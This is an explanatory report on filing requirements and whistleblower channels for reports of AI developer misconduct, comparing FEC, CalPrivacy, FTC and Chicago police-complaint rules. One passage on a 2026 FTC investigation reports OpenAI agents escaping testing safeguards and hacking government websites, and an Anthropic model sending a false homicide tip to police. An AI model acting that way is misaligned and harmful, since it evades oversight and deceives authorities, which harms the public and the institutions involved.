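# Filing requirements and whistleblower channels for reports of AI developer misconduct

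## What a filing requirement asks for and how it screens reports

A filing requirement is a condition of form or content that a report of wrongdoing must meet before the body receiving it will treat it as a valid complaint. Some regulators, ombudsmen and companies require little more than a description of what happened. Others require a name and address, a notarized signature, supporting documents and the identity of whoever is to blame. Filing requirements are one way to screen reports, that is, to separate those staff will pursue from those they will drop, but they also exclude some true reports.

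These rules matter for AI because AI companies do much of their safety testing in private. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, argues that employees can detect the risks far better than regulators can, since the technology moves quickly and few outsiders understand it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found a similar pattern in other industries. In at least 90% of the well-known cases it examined, which date from 1978 to 2020, the whistleblower worked for the organisation that had done wrong.

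### Complaints, tips and protected disclosures

A complaint is a formal request for a body to act against someone, and the body may have to reply or decide. A tip is information that a body may use or ignore. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. The same letter can be both a tip that the regulator may ignore and a disclosure that protects its writer from dismissal.

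An invented case, called the test report, makes the channels easier to compare. A safety evaluator, who tests an AI company's models for dangerous behaviour, believes the company released a model without a safeguard that its published safety framework requires. The evaluator has two internal messages suggesting this, does not know who ordered the release, and fears being identified.

In a similar real dispute, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models posing a high cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and read it as requiring the safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously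 for long periods, which it believed this one could not. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. An insider's messages might show how the company had read the framework, or they might show that the insider had misread it, and a filing rule has to allow for both.

### The parts of a filing requirement

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, asks for nearly everything a body can ask for. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Title 11*, a complaint must give the filer's full name and address. For the test report, this is the most burdensome condition. Some other bodies keep the filer's name confidential, and some accept anonymous reports. Even then, when few people know the facts, the employer can guess who reported them, a point that *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) takes from earlier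 theoretical work. If only a handful of colleagues received the evaluator's two messages, copies of those messages may identify the filer as clearly as a signature would.

The FEC also requires a sworn statement, made under oath or under penalty of perjury, so that a knowing lie in it is a crime. Filers need not swear to more than they know. The FEC asks them to separate what they know personally from what they believe on other grounds, and to give the source of those beliefs. The evaluator could swear to having received two messages and to believing, because of them, that the safeguard was missing. Frightened people may not notice that distinction, and some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from Chicago's affidavit rule for complaints against police.

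Many bodies ask for the name of a respondent, the person or company accused in the complaint. Illinois General Assembly's *Section 150.20 Form of Complaint*, a rule for complaints about election administration, requires the respondent's name, the legal provision broken, and the time, place and nature of the offence. The evaluator can name the company, but the test report would fail if a form required the name of the responsible manager.

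With particulars of this kind, the accused knows what to answer. A comparable election rule published by the Iowa Legislature calls for enough detail to inform both the respondent and the presiding officer of the alleged violation. Evidence is harder to supply. The FEC asks only for records that the filer has or knows of, but an agency's staff can demand much more in practice. Harry Markopolos spent nine years telling the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud. At one point he showed that too few options contracts existed for Madoff's stated strategy. Casey and Niblett's *Noise Reduction* quotes his later conclusion that only a recording of Madoff confessing would have satisfied the agency.

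Standing is the rule on who may file. The FEC accepts complaints from any person who believes a violation has occurred or is about to occur, but other bodies accept them only from employees or people the conduct has harmed. The evaluator, as an employee, would usually qualify, though a contractor doing the same tests might not.

Subject-matter requirements are harder to meet. A regulator acts on breaches of the laws it enforces, and a company's safety framework is ordinarily a voluntary commitment. In January 2026, California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. In places without a similar law, the test report may describe a real danger that no regulator has the authority to address.

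Most bodies also set a deadline. vLex's *Edelman v. Lynchburg College* summarizes the US Supreme Court's reasoning on deadlines and oaths in a 2002 job discrimination case. The deadline is meant to get claims filed before they go stale, and the oath spares employers the expense of answering someone who is not sure enough to risk perjury. According to FindLaw, Leonard Edelman sent the federal discrimination agency an unsworn letter in November 1997 and supplied the oath later, and two lower courts rejected his claim. The Supreme Court upheld the agency's regulation, which is quoted in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*. The regulation lets a filer correct "technical defects or omissions", including a missing oath, and keep the original filing date.

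Adding a required oath after filing is called cure, and the Court allowed it for a practical reason. According to Wisconsin Law Journal's *00-1072 Edelman v. Lynchburg College* (2002), people without lawyers may not know that they need an oath, and they should not forfeit a claim for that. The employer's interest is protected as long as the oath arrives before the employer has to respond. An agency can therefore read a report first and ask for the oath afterwards, which is a much milder rule than refusing to read unsworn reports.

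### What a defective filing can cost

If a filing has a defect, the body may have no duty to reply and may not investigate, and the filer may lose legal protection or a money award. A defect can have some of these effects without the others.

Someone who files a valid complaint has some power to make the body deal with it. According to the FEC's guide for filers, a person who believes the FEC wrongly dismissed a complaint, or took too long to act on it, can petition a federal court in Washington. A person who sends a tip generally has no such recourse, though some laws require a response to whistleblowers. The European Union's whistleblowing directive, for example, requires acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months.

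A filer whose complaint does not meet the requirements may also lose the chance of an investigation. The FEC takes no action on such a complaint but still sends a copy to the people accused. The filer then has 15 days to correct it. A filer who cannot do so has warned the accused and gained nothing. The loss is smaller where a regulator can open an own-initiative investigation, which it can begin without a valid complaint. The FEC has a version of this power, which covers information it finds in its normal supervisory work and referrals from other agencies. Where the power is broad, the regulator can still treat an invalid complaint as a tip.

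Legal protection usually depends instead on who received the report, what it was about, and what the reporter believed. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of a violation of law made to the government or within the company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that if releasing a model broke no law, the statute does not protect an employee who reports that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Federal immunity for revealing trade secrets covers confidential reports of suspected violations to officials or to a lawyer, but not sending the same documents to a newspaper.

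Legal standards for the reporter's state of mind tend to be looser. A common one is "reasonable cause to believe", which protects a reporter whose belief was reasonable given what was known, even if it proves wrong. Ganz and Koch would judge reasonableness by what a person with similar expertise would have believed in the same circumstances. They would protect both spoken and written reports, whatever the reporter's motive. They also want explicit protection for concerns that employees raise as part of their normal duties, because otherwise a company could argue that the evaluator in the test report was only doing the job and made no protected disclosure.

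A strict filing requirement can give an agency a financial incentive to reject tips, but only if the programme pays for information. Casey and Niblett observe that an agency free to reject tips as insufficient could reject them all, investigate anyway and keep the reward. The public would still get its investigation, so only the reporter would lose.

### The case for requirements and the case against

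The main argument for filing requirements is that agencies have too few staff to handle the reports they receive. The SEC receives tens of thousands of tips a year and, by one count, has a team of 30 to 50 people to handle them. Casey and Niblett give an example in which an agency has 100 accurate tips and 400 inaccurate ones, cannot tell them apart, and can investigate only 50. If it picks tips at random, it will find ten frauds on average.

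Their remedy is to make reporting cost something. Suppose a reporter bears a cost *c*, has a probability *p* of being proved right, and would then receive a share *r* of damages *D*. Reporting pays when *r* is greater than *c*/(*pD*). They set the damages at $20 million and the cost at $250,000. A reporter with strong information is certain to win, and one with weak information wins one time in ten. The first will come forward for any share above 1.25%, the second only for a share above 12.5%. A share between those figures therefore attracts strong reports and deters weak ones. If anonymity and protection cut the cost to zero, both thresholds fall to zero too, and everyone with a hunch files. A cost that falls mainly on reporters who turn out to be wrong, such as paying the other side's legal fees, widens the gap between the thresholds.

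A laboratory experiment lends this some support. Mechtenberg and colleagues had participants, nearly all of them students, play employers who could misbehave, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who could investigate. In one version, filing a report protected the employee from dismissal. Among less productive employees, whom employers had a financial reason to dismiss, this protection raised reporting of real misbehaviour from 76% to 97%, and reporting where nothing had happened from 23% to 81%. Prosecutors then investigated 65% of reports instead of 93%. Multiplying the reporting and investigation rates for these employees shows that the chance of misbehaviour being reported and then investigated fell from about 71% to about 63%. However, the game treated every report as reasonable on its face, and a real authority can reject an obviously empty one.

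Writing a complaint now takes much less effort. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, expects 228,600 new complaints this year, 15% more than it budgeted for, and partly blames consumers' use of AI, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. The service plans a registration stage to check that complaints are within its remit and ready to investigate before a caseworker sees them. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that up to a third of complaints in one sample looked AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted, and that some took caseworkers significant time to verify. None of this shows that the complaints lack merit, as National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* also cautions. But staff can now infer little about how serious a filer is from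 a complaint's length and legal polish, whereas an oath or a fee still requires the filer to risk or pay something.

Fairness is another reason for filing requirements. An accusation can take up the accused's time and damage their reputation even if it fails, and they need to know what it is to answer it. The threat of perjury also deters deliberate lies, though it doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

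But fear of retaliation can discourage people from reporting. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and at least 43% worried about it. Employees of AI companies can have an unusual amount to lose. Shares and similar instruments make up around half of engineers' pay at Anthropic, according to self-reported figures cited by Ganz and Koch, and foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose their visas. If reporters must give their names, they face all of these risks as soon as they file.

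The cost argument also depends on reporters knowing how strong their case is and not minding risk. Casey and Niblett acknowledge that costs may otherwise deter people with good information. The evaluator who has two messages but no view of the final decision is one such person. Casey and Niblett also concede that lowering the cost of reporting may be better where conscience matters more than money. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in at least 87% of their cases. Their sample is small and leans towards famous whistleblowers, but it suggests that a screen designed for people seeking rewards fits AI insiders poorly.

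Demanding evidence also has a weakness, because the record of who approved the release, and why, is in the company's systems. An agency with subpoena power can compel the company to produce that record, but the evaluator could get it only by taking more documents, at greater risk.

### The arithmetic of screening

Whether a requirement helps depends on whom it turns away and how many reports the staff can handle. In an invented example, a body that set no conditions would receive 1,000 reports, 100 of them well founded. One rule would keep 60 of the well-founded reports and 180 of the 900 unfounded ones. Another rule, which frightens insiders more than other people, would keep 20 of the well-founded reports and 360 of the unfounded ones.

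| | No rule | Rule that deters weak reports | Rule that deters insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports left | 1,000 | 240 | 380 |
| Founded reports left | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Founded share | 10% | 25% | about 5% |
| True finds with 150 random investigations | 15 | about 38 | about 8 |
| True finds with staff for all 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 20 |

The rule that deters weak reports also loses 40 true ones. If a body has staff for only 150 investigations, the rule is still well worth having because it raises the number of true reports found from 15 to about 38. If the body can investigate all 1,000 reports, the rule only does harm, cutting that number from 100 to 60. The two approaches break even at 600 investigations, where a body without the rule would also find 60. A requirement that helps a small office can therefore become a mistake once the office grows or finds a quicker way to sort reports.

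At every level of staffing, the rule that deters insiders is worse than no rule. It shortens the queue by more than 600 reports, which may look like success to the office, but it also halves the founded share. The office would not easily notice the problem, because it can count the reports that arrive and how many prove true, but not the people who read the form and closed it. Measuring that loss requires a comparison with a time or place where the rule did not apply.

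## Rules at three regulators, from a notarised complaint to an open letter

US regulators have no common standard for complaints. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) acts only on a notarised complaint from a named person. California's privacy agency lets people choose whether to swear to their complaints, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection regulator, takes reports by telephone. None of these agencies was created to supervise AI safety, but the privacy agency and the FTC already have some power over AI companies, and an AI regulator could copy any of the three agencies' rules.

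### The Federal Election Commission

The FEC's regulation, in eCFR's *Compliance Procedure*, requires filers to give their name and address and swear to the complaint in front of a notary. It lists the conditions on respondents, facts, sources and records only as things a complaint "should" contain.

The rules are therefore stricter about who is filing than about what that person knows. A notarised complaint with thin evidence can get further than an anonymous one with excellent evidence, although it must still describe a violation of campaign finance law. The notary confirms who signed the complaint but does not check whether its contents are true. The FEC encourages electronic notarisation where state law permits it, which saves filers a trip but does not help people who are afraid to give their names.

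This may suit campaign finance better than AI. Campaigns publicly report their finances, and commissioners consult those reports when they weigh a complaint. A rival or a watchdog group can write a good complaint from public records and has little to fear from signing it. The evidence in the test report exists only inside the company, so almost anyone who could write that complaint would risk their job.

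The FEC's General Counsel, its chief lawyer, first checks that the complaint substantially meets the technical requirements. If it does, the General Counsel has five working days to notify each accused party, called a respondent, and send them a copy. Respondents then have 15 days to argue that the FEC should take no action. The FEC can dismiss the complaint during that time, but it cannot act against a respondent until it has considered the response or the 15 days have passed. It can investigate only if four commissioners vote that there is reason to believe someone broke the law or is about to.

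The accused can therefore have the complaint for weeks before anyone can subpoena records. In that time, an AI company that received a copy of the test report could work out who had access to the two messages, and a dishonest company could delete them.

The same five-day limit applies to a defective complaint. The respondents' copy comes with a notice that the FEC will take no action on the complaint and that the filer can still correct it. If the filer does, the respondents get the corrected version and a new 15 days to answer.

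Respondents may have reason to know about a complaint that the FEC will not pursue. The FEC must keep its own handling of a case confidential, but filers are free to publish their complaints, and a candidate may need to answer an accusation that is already in the news. The FEC could still return a defective complaint to the filer alone and notify the respondents only if the filer corrected it. That would protect a frightened insider who forgot to have the complaint notarised, without doing much harm to the accused.

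The FEC's procedure for cases it opens itself shows that an agency can inform the accused without exposing a source. The FEC sends respondents a staff report setting out the alleged facts and the legal basis. But the campaign finance statute forbids the FEC to investigate solely on a complaint from someone who has not told the agency who they are.

The FEC asks even more of people who report their own violations. They must give a complete account of the facts with all relevant records, explain how they discovered the violation and describe what they have done about it. In return, the FEC generally negotiates penalties 25% to 75% lower than in other cases. An insider who reports someone else risks being named and gets no comparable benefit.

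### CalPrivacy's sworn and unsworn complaints

The California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, enforces the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. California voters created the agency in 2020. It had 54 positions and a budget of about $15.8 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Anyone may file a complaint, sworn or unsworn, including people who live outside California.

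Section 7300 of the state's privacy regulations sets the conditions for a sworn complaint. In the copy that a privacy compliance company publishes as Prighter's *Sworn Complaints Filed with the Agency*, the filer must:

- identify the business or person accused of breaking the privacy law;
- state the facts behind each alleged violation and include any supporting documents or other evidence;
- authorise the agency and the accused to communicate about the complaint, including by disclosing it and any related information;
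- give a name and current contact details;
- sign and submit the complaint under penalty of perjury.

A complaint to CalPrivacy does not need to be notarised. For an insider, the hardest condition to accept is probably the consent to disclosure, which covers any information relating to the complaint, with no exception for the filer's name. Unlike the FEC, CalPrivacy does not have to send the complaint to the business, but a filer who has signed the consent has no say in whether it does.

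In exchange, the agency must tell the filer in writing what it has done or plans to do, and why. The underlying statute, in Justia's *Section 1798.199.45* (2023), requires this even if the agency declines to investigate. In deciding whether to investigate, the agency may consider whether the business meant to break the law and whether it had already tried to fix the problem. The regulation's one exception is that staff may reject duplicate complaints from the same person without notice.

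CalPrivacy can investigate a business after an unsworn complaint, even an anonymous one. Section 7301, reproduced in Prighter's *Investigations*, allows the agency to investigate on a sworn complaint or on its own initiative, and gives unsworn and anonymous complaints as examples of what might prompt it to act on its own initiative. An unsworn complaint is therefore legally a tip. Swearing to the complaint entitles the filer to an explanation.

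The California Privacy Protection Agency warns in *Submit a complaint* that its staff cannot ask follow-up questions of someone who complains anonymously, without leaving contact details. They would almost certainly have questions about a report as technical as the evaluator's.

People can also file an unsworn complaint and leave contact details, which lets staff ask questions without the filer risking perjury or signing the consent. An email address created for the purpose might be enough, and would let the filer exchange messages with staff anonymously. However, declining to sign the consent does not guarantee confidentiality. The California Privacy Protection Agency warns all filers on its *Consumer Complaint Form* (2023) that it may use and disclose their personal information to enforce the privacy law, including in legal proceedings.

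The paper form is less strict about evidence than the regulation. Filers describe their supporting material and keep it, though the agency may request it later. The evaluator could therefore describe the two messages and see how staff responded before deciding whether to hand over copies that might reveal who had received them.

### CalPrivacy's complaint numbers

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) opened its complaint system on July 6, 2023, and received 2,176 complaints in roughly the first year, according to a presentation by its head of enforcement (Macko, 2024, *Enforcement Update & Priorities*). The cumulative total reached 8,265 by early September 2025 (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025, *Enforcement Update*) and 12,546 by the end of March 2026 (Macko, 2026, *Enforcement Update*).

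| Period | Complaints | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| July 6, 2023 to June 30, 2024 | 2,176 | about 42 |
| July 1, 2024 to September 8, 2025 | 6,089 | about 98 |
| September 9, 2025 to March 31, 2026 | 4,281 | about 147 |

Macko told the California Privacy Protection Agency's board in May 2026 that complaints were rising by about 125% a year and had not yet levelled off (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026, meeting transcript). Growth may have slowed more than that suggests, because Macko had already put the rate at about 150 complaints a week in September 2025, almost exactly the average for the following seven months (Whitelock and Mulligan, 2025, *California Privacy Protection Agency Heralds a "New Era of Privacy Enforcement"*).

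The agency has published very little about how many filers choose to swear to their complaints. LaCasse's *CPPA debuts new CPRA complaint form* reports that 77% of the first 13 complaints, or ten, were sworn. The agency's later enforcement updates break complaints down by subject but don't separate sworn from unsworn ones.

Even a large sample would be a poor guide to what insiders would do, because most of CalPrivacy's filers are consumers. Their most common complaint concerns the right to have a business delete their data. Signing such a complaint reveals little to the business, which already has the consumer's name and cannot fire them.

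Data on the outcomes of sworn and unsworn complaints would be more useful. The same staff handle both kinds under the same law, so CalPrivacy could compare how often each leads to an investigation or a proven violation. The comparison would show how many good cases the agency would have lost by refusing unsworn complaints. It would not by itself show that an oath improves reports, since people with stronger evidence may be more willing to swear to their complaints.

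CalPrivacy can read far more complaints than it can investigate. In 2024 staff reviewed every complaint, generally within a week. By September 2025 the agency had hundreds of open investigations, some prompted by press reports or information from other regulators. Macko told the board in 2026 that the division must look for the most promising and consequential cases, and that staffing limits how many it can pursue at once. Replying to filers also takes considerable staff time, so promising them a reasoned answer draws on the same budget as investigations. When a board member asked whether AI could help sort complaints by merit, Macko said staff were discussing it with the agency's IT specialists.

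The board's chair, Jennifer Urban, suggested that staff could also use trends across complaints to choose cases, and Macko agreed. This makes unsworn complaints more valuable, because twenty brief reports about one company can reveal a problem that no single report proves. Trends help less with a danger that only a few employees can see, since the evaluator's complaint might be the only one. A single complaint can still be enough, as when a consumer's complaint led to CalPrivacy's case against Tractor Supply, a rural retailer that had to pay more than $1 million.

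CalPrivacy regulates AI mainly through its rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from January 1, 2027. The rules let consumers opt out when a business uses automated technology to make significant decisions about them, for example in employment, housing, education or healthcare. A job applicant could complain that an employer had ignored such an opt-out. Separate rules already require some businesses to assess activities that pose a significant risk to consumers' privacy. These rules don't cover whether a model could help someone attack a computer network.

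### The Federal Trade Commission and Shane Jones's letter

The FTC requires the least. Under *Complaint or request for Commission action* (2024), a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a person can complain through the agency's complaint website, by telephone or in a signed statement. The statement should describe the alleged violation of law, give the name and address of whoever is responsible, and include any available supporting information. The rule expressly requires no forms or formal procedures. CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, checked in May 2025, has the same wording.

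None of these routes requires an oath, but the FTC does not promise filers the reasoned decision that CalPrivacy promises for sworn complaints. Filers also do not become parties to any case that follows.

In March 2024, Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, sent an open letter to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, about Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image generator built on an OpenAI model. Jones had tested the tool and found that it produced violent and sexualised images, sometimes in response to innocuous requests. Jones had raised the problem inside Microsoft in December 2023 and later took it to members of Congress. The letter said that Microsoft had refused to withdraw the tool while it improved the safeguards. Jones also wanted the company to add warnings and to change an app store rating that presented the tool as suitable for everyone.

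The FTC confirmed receiving the letter and declined to comment further. Within days of the press coverage, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts that had produced the images. No FTC case over the image generator became public.

Jones provided much more than the FTC requires, including a name, an employer, a specific product and examples. An anonymous phone call would also have been a valid report, and neither the call nor the letter would have obliged the FTC to act. The letter also brought publicity, which probably did more to change the product than the FTC's complaint process did.

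Publicity worked for Jones partly because reporters could check the claim by typing the same prompts and looking at the pictures. They could not check the evaluator's claim this way, because a model may behave normally in ordinary use but lack a safeguard against a rare and dangerous request. The public would have to trust the author of an open letter about the test report unless the letter included the internal messages.

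### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC has since opened a much larger inquiry. It began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify under oath.

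The subpoenas followed a series of public incidents. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes OpenAI agents that escaped testing safeguards and hacked government websites, among other targets. It also mentions an Anthropic model that sent a false homicide tip to law enforcement in Philadelphia. That incident is a new problem for tip lines, since software may be able to use a channel open to anyone without a person's knowledge. Requiring a notary would have stopped that tip, but a much simpler check that a person was filing it would have too.

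The press reports do not trace the investigation to a complaint. The FTC has declined to discuss it in detail, so an insider's tip could have contributed, but the agency didn't need one. When an agency investigates on its own initiative, nobody has to sign a complaint or meet any other filing requirement, and investigators can demand the company's records directly.

Its weakness is that something has to draw the agency's attention first, as hacked websites did in 2026. The evaluator in the test report is trying to warn of a missing safeguard before it causes an incident, when there may be nothing for outsiders to notice. A tip could also make a broad investigation more efficient. Investigators would learn from two internal messages which release to ask about and roughly when the company made the decision. The FTC could then demand the approval records without revealing that it had seen the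 messages.

### The test report at CalPrivacy and the FTC

The evaluator could meet the formal conditions at either agency, and could avoid swearing an oath at both.

| | FEC | CalPrivacy, sworn | CalPrivacy, unsworn | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filer's name | Required | Required | Optional | Signature required only on a written statement |
| Oath | Yes, before a notary | Yes, without a notary | No | No |
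| Does the accused get a copy? | Yes, even if the complaint is defective | Possibly, and the filer must consent | Possibly, without the filer's signed consent | Not automatically |
| Reply promised to the filer | Notice of the outcome | Decision with reasons | None | None |
| Subject | Campaign finance | Consumer privacy | Consumer privacy | Mainly unfair or deceptive practices and competition |

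At CalPrivacy, the evaluator could name the company, describe the two messages and leave out who ordered the release, because the agency does not require the name of a responsible manager. The paper form has boxes for "Other" and "Don't know/not sure", so the evaluator could submit a complaint about a missing AI safeguard even if no listed category fits. The complaint would fail on review, because releasing a model without a promised safeguard does not in itself violate anyone's rights under the privacy law.

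A sworn complaint would be riskier for the evaluator, who would have agreed to let the company see it and would then receive a letter explaining that CalPrivacy could not act. An unsworn complaint carries less risk and might still reach the right office. CalPrivacy can refer complaints to other agencies, including the California Department of Justice, which is headed by the Attorney General and enforces the state's frontier AI law, SB 53. But a referral would depend on a privacy specialist recognising a possible breach of a different law.

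The report would fall within CalPrivacy's remit if the missing safeguard were a filter that stopped the model from revealing users' personal information. With the same two messages, and still unsure who was responsible, the evaluator could then allege a privacy violation, and an anonymous complaint could start an investigation.

The FTC's subject matter is broader, but the evaluator would need to present the safety problem as a consumer protection problem, such as deception. The FTC generally treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If the company publicly promised a safeguard and released the model without it, the promise may have been misleading. The company could reply that ordinary customers do not choose a chatbot by reading its safety framework. It could also reply that the framework did not require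 the safeguard for this model, as OpenAI did in answering the Midas Project.

The other way is to argue that the release is unfair. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A model that helps criminals break into a hospital's network may harm people who never used it. The evaluator would have to persuade the FTC that these people count as injured consumers and that the missing safeguard made the injury likely.

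If the company had required the safeguard only in an unpublished internal policy, the deception argument would largely disappear, although the model would be just as dangerous. The evaluator would have to argue unfairness instead, which is harder. The evaluator could still call the telephone line, and FTC staff would have more reason to listen than they had in 2024 because an investigation of AI companies' safeguards is already under way.

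## Chicago's sworn affidavit rule for complaints against police

Between 2004 and 2021, investigators in Chicago could not finish most investigations of complaints from the public against police officers unless somebody swore to the complaint. Thousands of complaints failed because nobody did. CalPrivacy makes the oath optional but has published too little to show what difference an oath makes. When the Chicago office where people had to sign moved across the city in 2011, an economist measured how many complaints a longer trip stopped.

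### How the rule worked

An Illinois law that took effect in January 2004 required anyone filing a complaint against a police officer to support it with an affidavit, a written statement made under oath. The city's contracts with its police unions had similar clauses. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Use of the Affidavit Override in Disciplinary Investigations* (2020), the affidavit certified that the allegations were true and correct. The FEC is more lenient because it lets filers swear to a belief.

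People could start a complaint by phone, online, by mail or at a police station. *Going the Extra Mile* (Ba 2020) describes a harder second step, signing an affidavit. From late 2010, complainants had to sign it at the oversight agency's office. Before then, an investigator could travel to them. If nobody signed, the agency closed the case as "not sustained", the same label it gave to allegations it had investigated and failed to prove. The officer never had to answer the allegation, and it did not stay on the officer's disciplinary history, where complaints with an affidavit remained for five years.

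Before anyone signed an affidavit, investigators could collect video and police reports and talk to witnesses. The rule barred only interviewing the accused officer. Anyone who knew about the incident could sign, including people who had not seen it. The rule had exceptions, including allegations of crimes and complaints from the police department's own employees.

### Ba's study of the office move

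Ba studied incidents from January 2011 to July 2014. The period starts after signing at the office became compulsory and ends around when complaint records became public, which might have changed how officers and complainants behaved. Of 15,039 complaints, 6,763 came from civilians. About 70% of these civilian complaints were what Ba calls serious, which concerned force, verbal abuse, searches, arrests and treatment in custody. The rest alleged a failure to provide service, such as a slow response to an emergency call or a refusal to arrest a suspect. Complainants signed affidavits in 52% of the serious cases and 31% of the service cases.

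On December 19, 2011, the agency moved its office about five miles, from the South Side to the Near West Side, without advance notice. Two subway lines had served the old office, but only buses served the new one. The trip became longer for people on the South Side, where many complaints came from, and shorter for people near the new office. Citywide, the share of complaints with a signed affidavit fell from 50.7% before the move to 43.7% after it.

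That drop could have had other causes, such as a change in the kinds of complaint people were making. Ba therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in signing in areas that ended up farther from the office with the change in areas that ended up nearer. In simplified form, the equation is:

Probability of signing = *β* × distance + beat effect + month effect + controls

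A beat is a small patrol area. The beat effect removes lasting differences between neighbourhoods, such as income or distrust of the police, and the month effect removes citywide changes. The controls cover the complainant's age, race and gender and details of the incident. *β* measures the effect of distance, as long as signing would have changed in the same way in both kinds of area if the office had not moved.

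For every additional 3.6 miles (one standard deviation), the chance of a signed affidavit fell by 6.2% for serious complaints and 16.3% for service complaints. These declines are relative to the average signing rates and equal about three and five percentage points, respectively. Ba also repeated the calculation using a false date, May 2011, for the office's move and found only small effects that were not statistically significant, which makes it less likely that an existing trend explains the result.

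Among Black complainants, the same extra distance cut signing by 10.6% overall and by 40.3% for service complaints, but Ba found no clear effect among white complainants. Because the records do not include complainants' home addresses, Ba measured distance from the place of the incident, which only roughly approximates each person's trip.

Distance also seems to have stopped some people from complaining at all, even though they could start a complaint from home. In majority-Black areas, a one-standard-deviation increase in distance reduced complaints per resident by 7.2% and signed affidavits per resident by 17.9%. Counts of unsigned complaints therefore miss some of the people the rule deterred.

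Ba found some evidence that policing became more aggressive where signing was harder. In majority-Hispanic areas, reported uses of force rose by 13.7% for each standard deviation increase in distance, but the effect was not significant citywide. This result is harder to interpret than the one on signing, because Ba's design relies on most officers not knowing about the move, at least at first, and it is unclear how they would have responded to a change they had not noticed.

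### A simulated rule without the trip

Ba then modeled how complainants decide whether to sign and how investigators decide whether to sustain a complaint, which means finding that the misconduct happened. The resulting simulation removes only the trip, although Ba describes it in the paper's introduction as removing the affidavit requirement. Complainants would still have to sign a statement, or swear an affidavit before a notary and mail it in.

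| | Serious complaints | Failure to provide service |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints with a signed affidavit | 52% | 31% |
| Change in signing per 3.6 miles | −6.2% | −16.3% |
| Simulated change in the share investigated | +5.11% | +37.58% |
| Simulated change in the share sustained | −9.8% | +8.1% |

The trip mattered much more for service complaints, many of which came from people who had asked the police for help. The increase in investigations of these complaints was largest in the most violent districts. Ba estimates that the average complainant would have given up about an hour's pay to complete a service complaint and three and a half hours' pay to complete a serious one, so a bus ride across the city could easily be more trouble than a service complaint was worth.

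The fall in the sustained share of serious complaints suggests that the trip had been keeping out weaker cases. If the people it deterred had weaker cases than those who made the trip, easier signing would bring those cases in and lower the share sustained. By the same reasoning, the rise for service complaints would mean that the trip had kept out some of the stronger ones. A single requirement could then improve one part of an agency's caseload and damage another.

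Even on that reading, a lower sustained share would not mean fewer officers held to account, because the complaints that succeeded under the old rule would presumably still succeed, along with some of the new ones. The drawback would be the staff time spent on new complaints that fail, which matters most for an agency that already has more cases than it can investigate.

The fall in the sustained share is also too large for this explanation. Adding 5.11% more investigations would lower the share by only about 4.9%, even if every new complaint failed. Ba's figure is twice that, and it comes from a calculation limited to complaints that people would sign under either rule. Removing the trip should make little difference to those complaints, so at least part of the fall probably comes from how the model simulates decisions. The 8.1% rise comes from the same calculation, so it also warrants caution.

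Ba separately estimated outcomes for complaints that people would sign only if they could avoid the trip, which better indicates what was lost under the rule. For serious allegations, investigators would sustain at most 5% of these complaints in nearly all majority-Black districts and more than 10% in some other districts. Under the actual rule, none of these complaints were sustained in any district.

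The share of complaints that investigators sustained is an uncertain measure of how many were true. Among serious complaints with a signed affidavit, investigators sustained 30.4% of those from white complainants, 11.1% of those from Hispanic complainants and 2.7% of those from Black complainants. The data cannot show how much of this gap came from differences in evidence and how much from whom investigators believed. Ba estimates that the typical Black complainant would have given up nearly four hours' pay to complete a serious complaint, about twice as much as the typical white complainant. This fits poorly with Casey and Niblett's argument that burdensome filing requirements attract strong reports, because the people willing to give up the most pay were the least likely to have their complaints sustained. However, their model assumes that people are rewarded for correct reports, and Chicago's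 complainants received no money.

Ba released a later version of the paper in November 2020, and its abstract reports the same pattern for sustained complaints. As of November 2026, Ba's list of publications showed no journal version.

### The affidavit override

Chicago could fully investigate a complaint without a sworn affidavit if it had objective, verifiable evidence, such as video, medical records or a witness statement. Under this procedure, called the affidavit override, the civilian oversight agency and the police department's internal affairs bureau could each ask the head of the other to let a case proceed. The civilian agency has been called the Civilian Office of Police Accountability, or COPA, since 2017.

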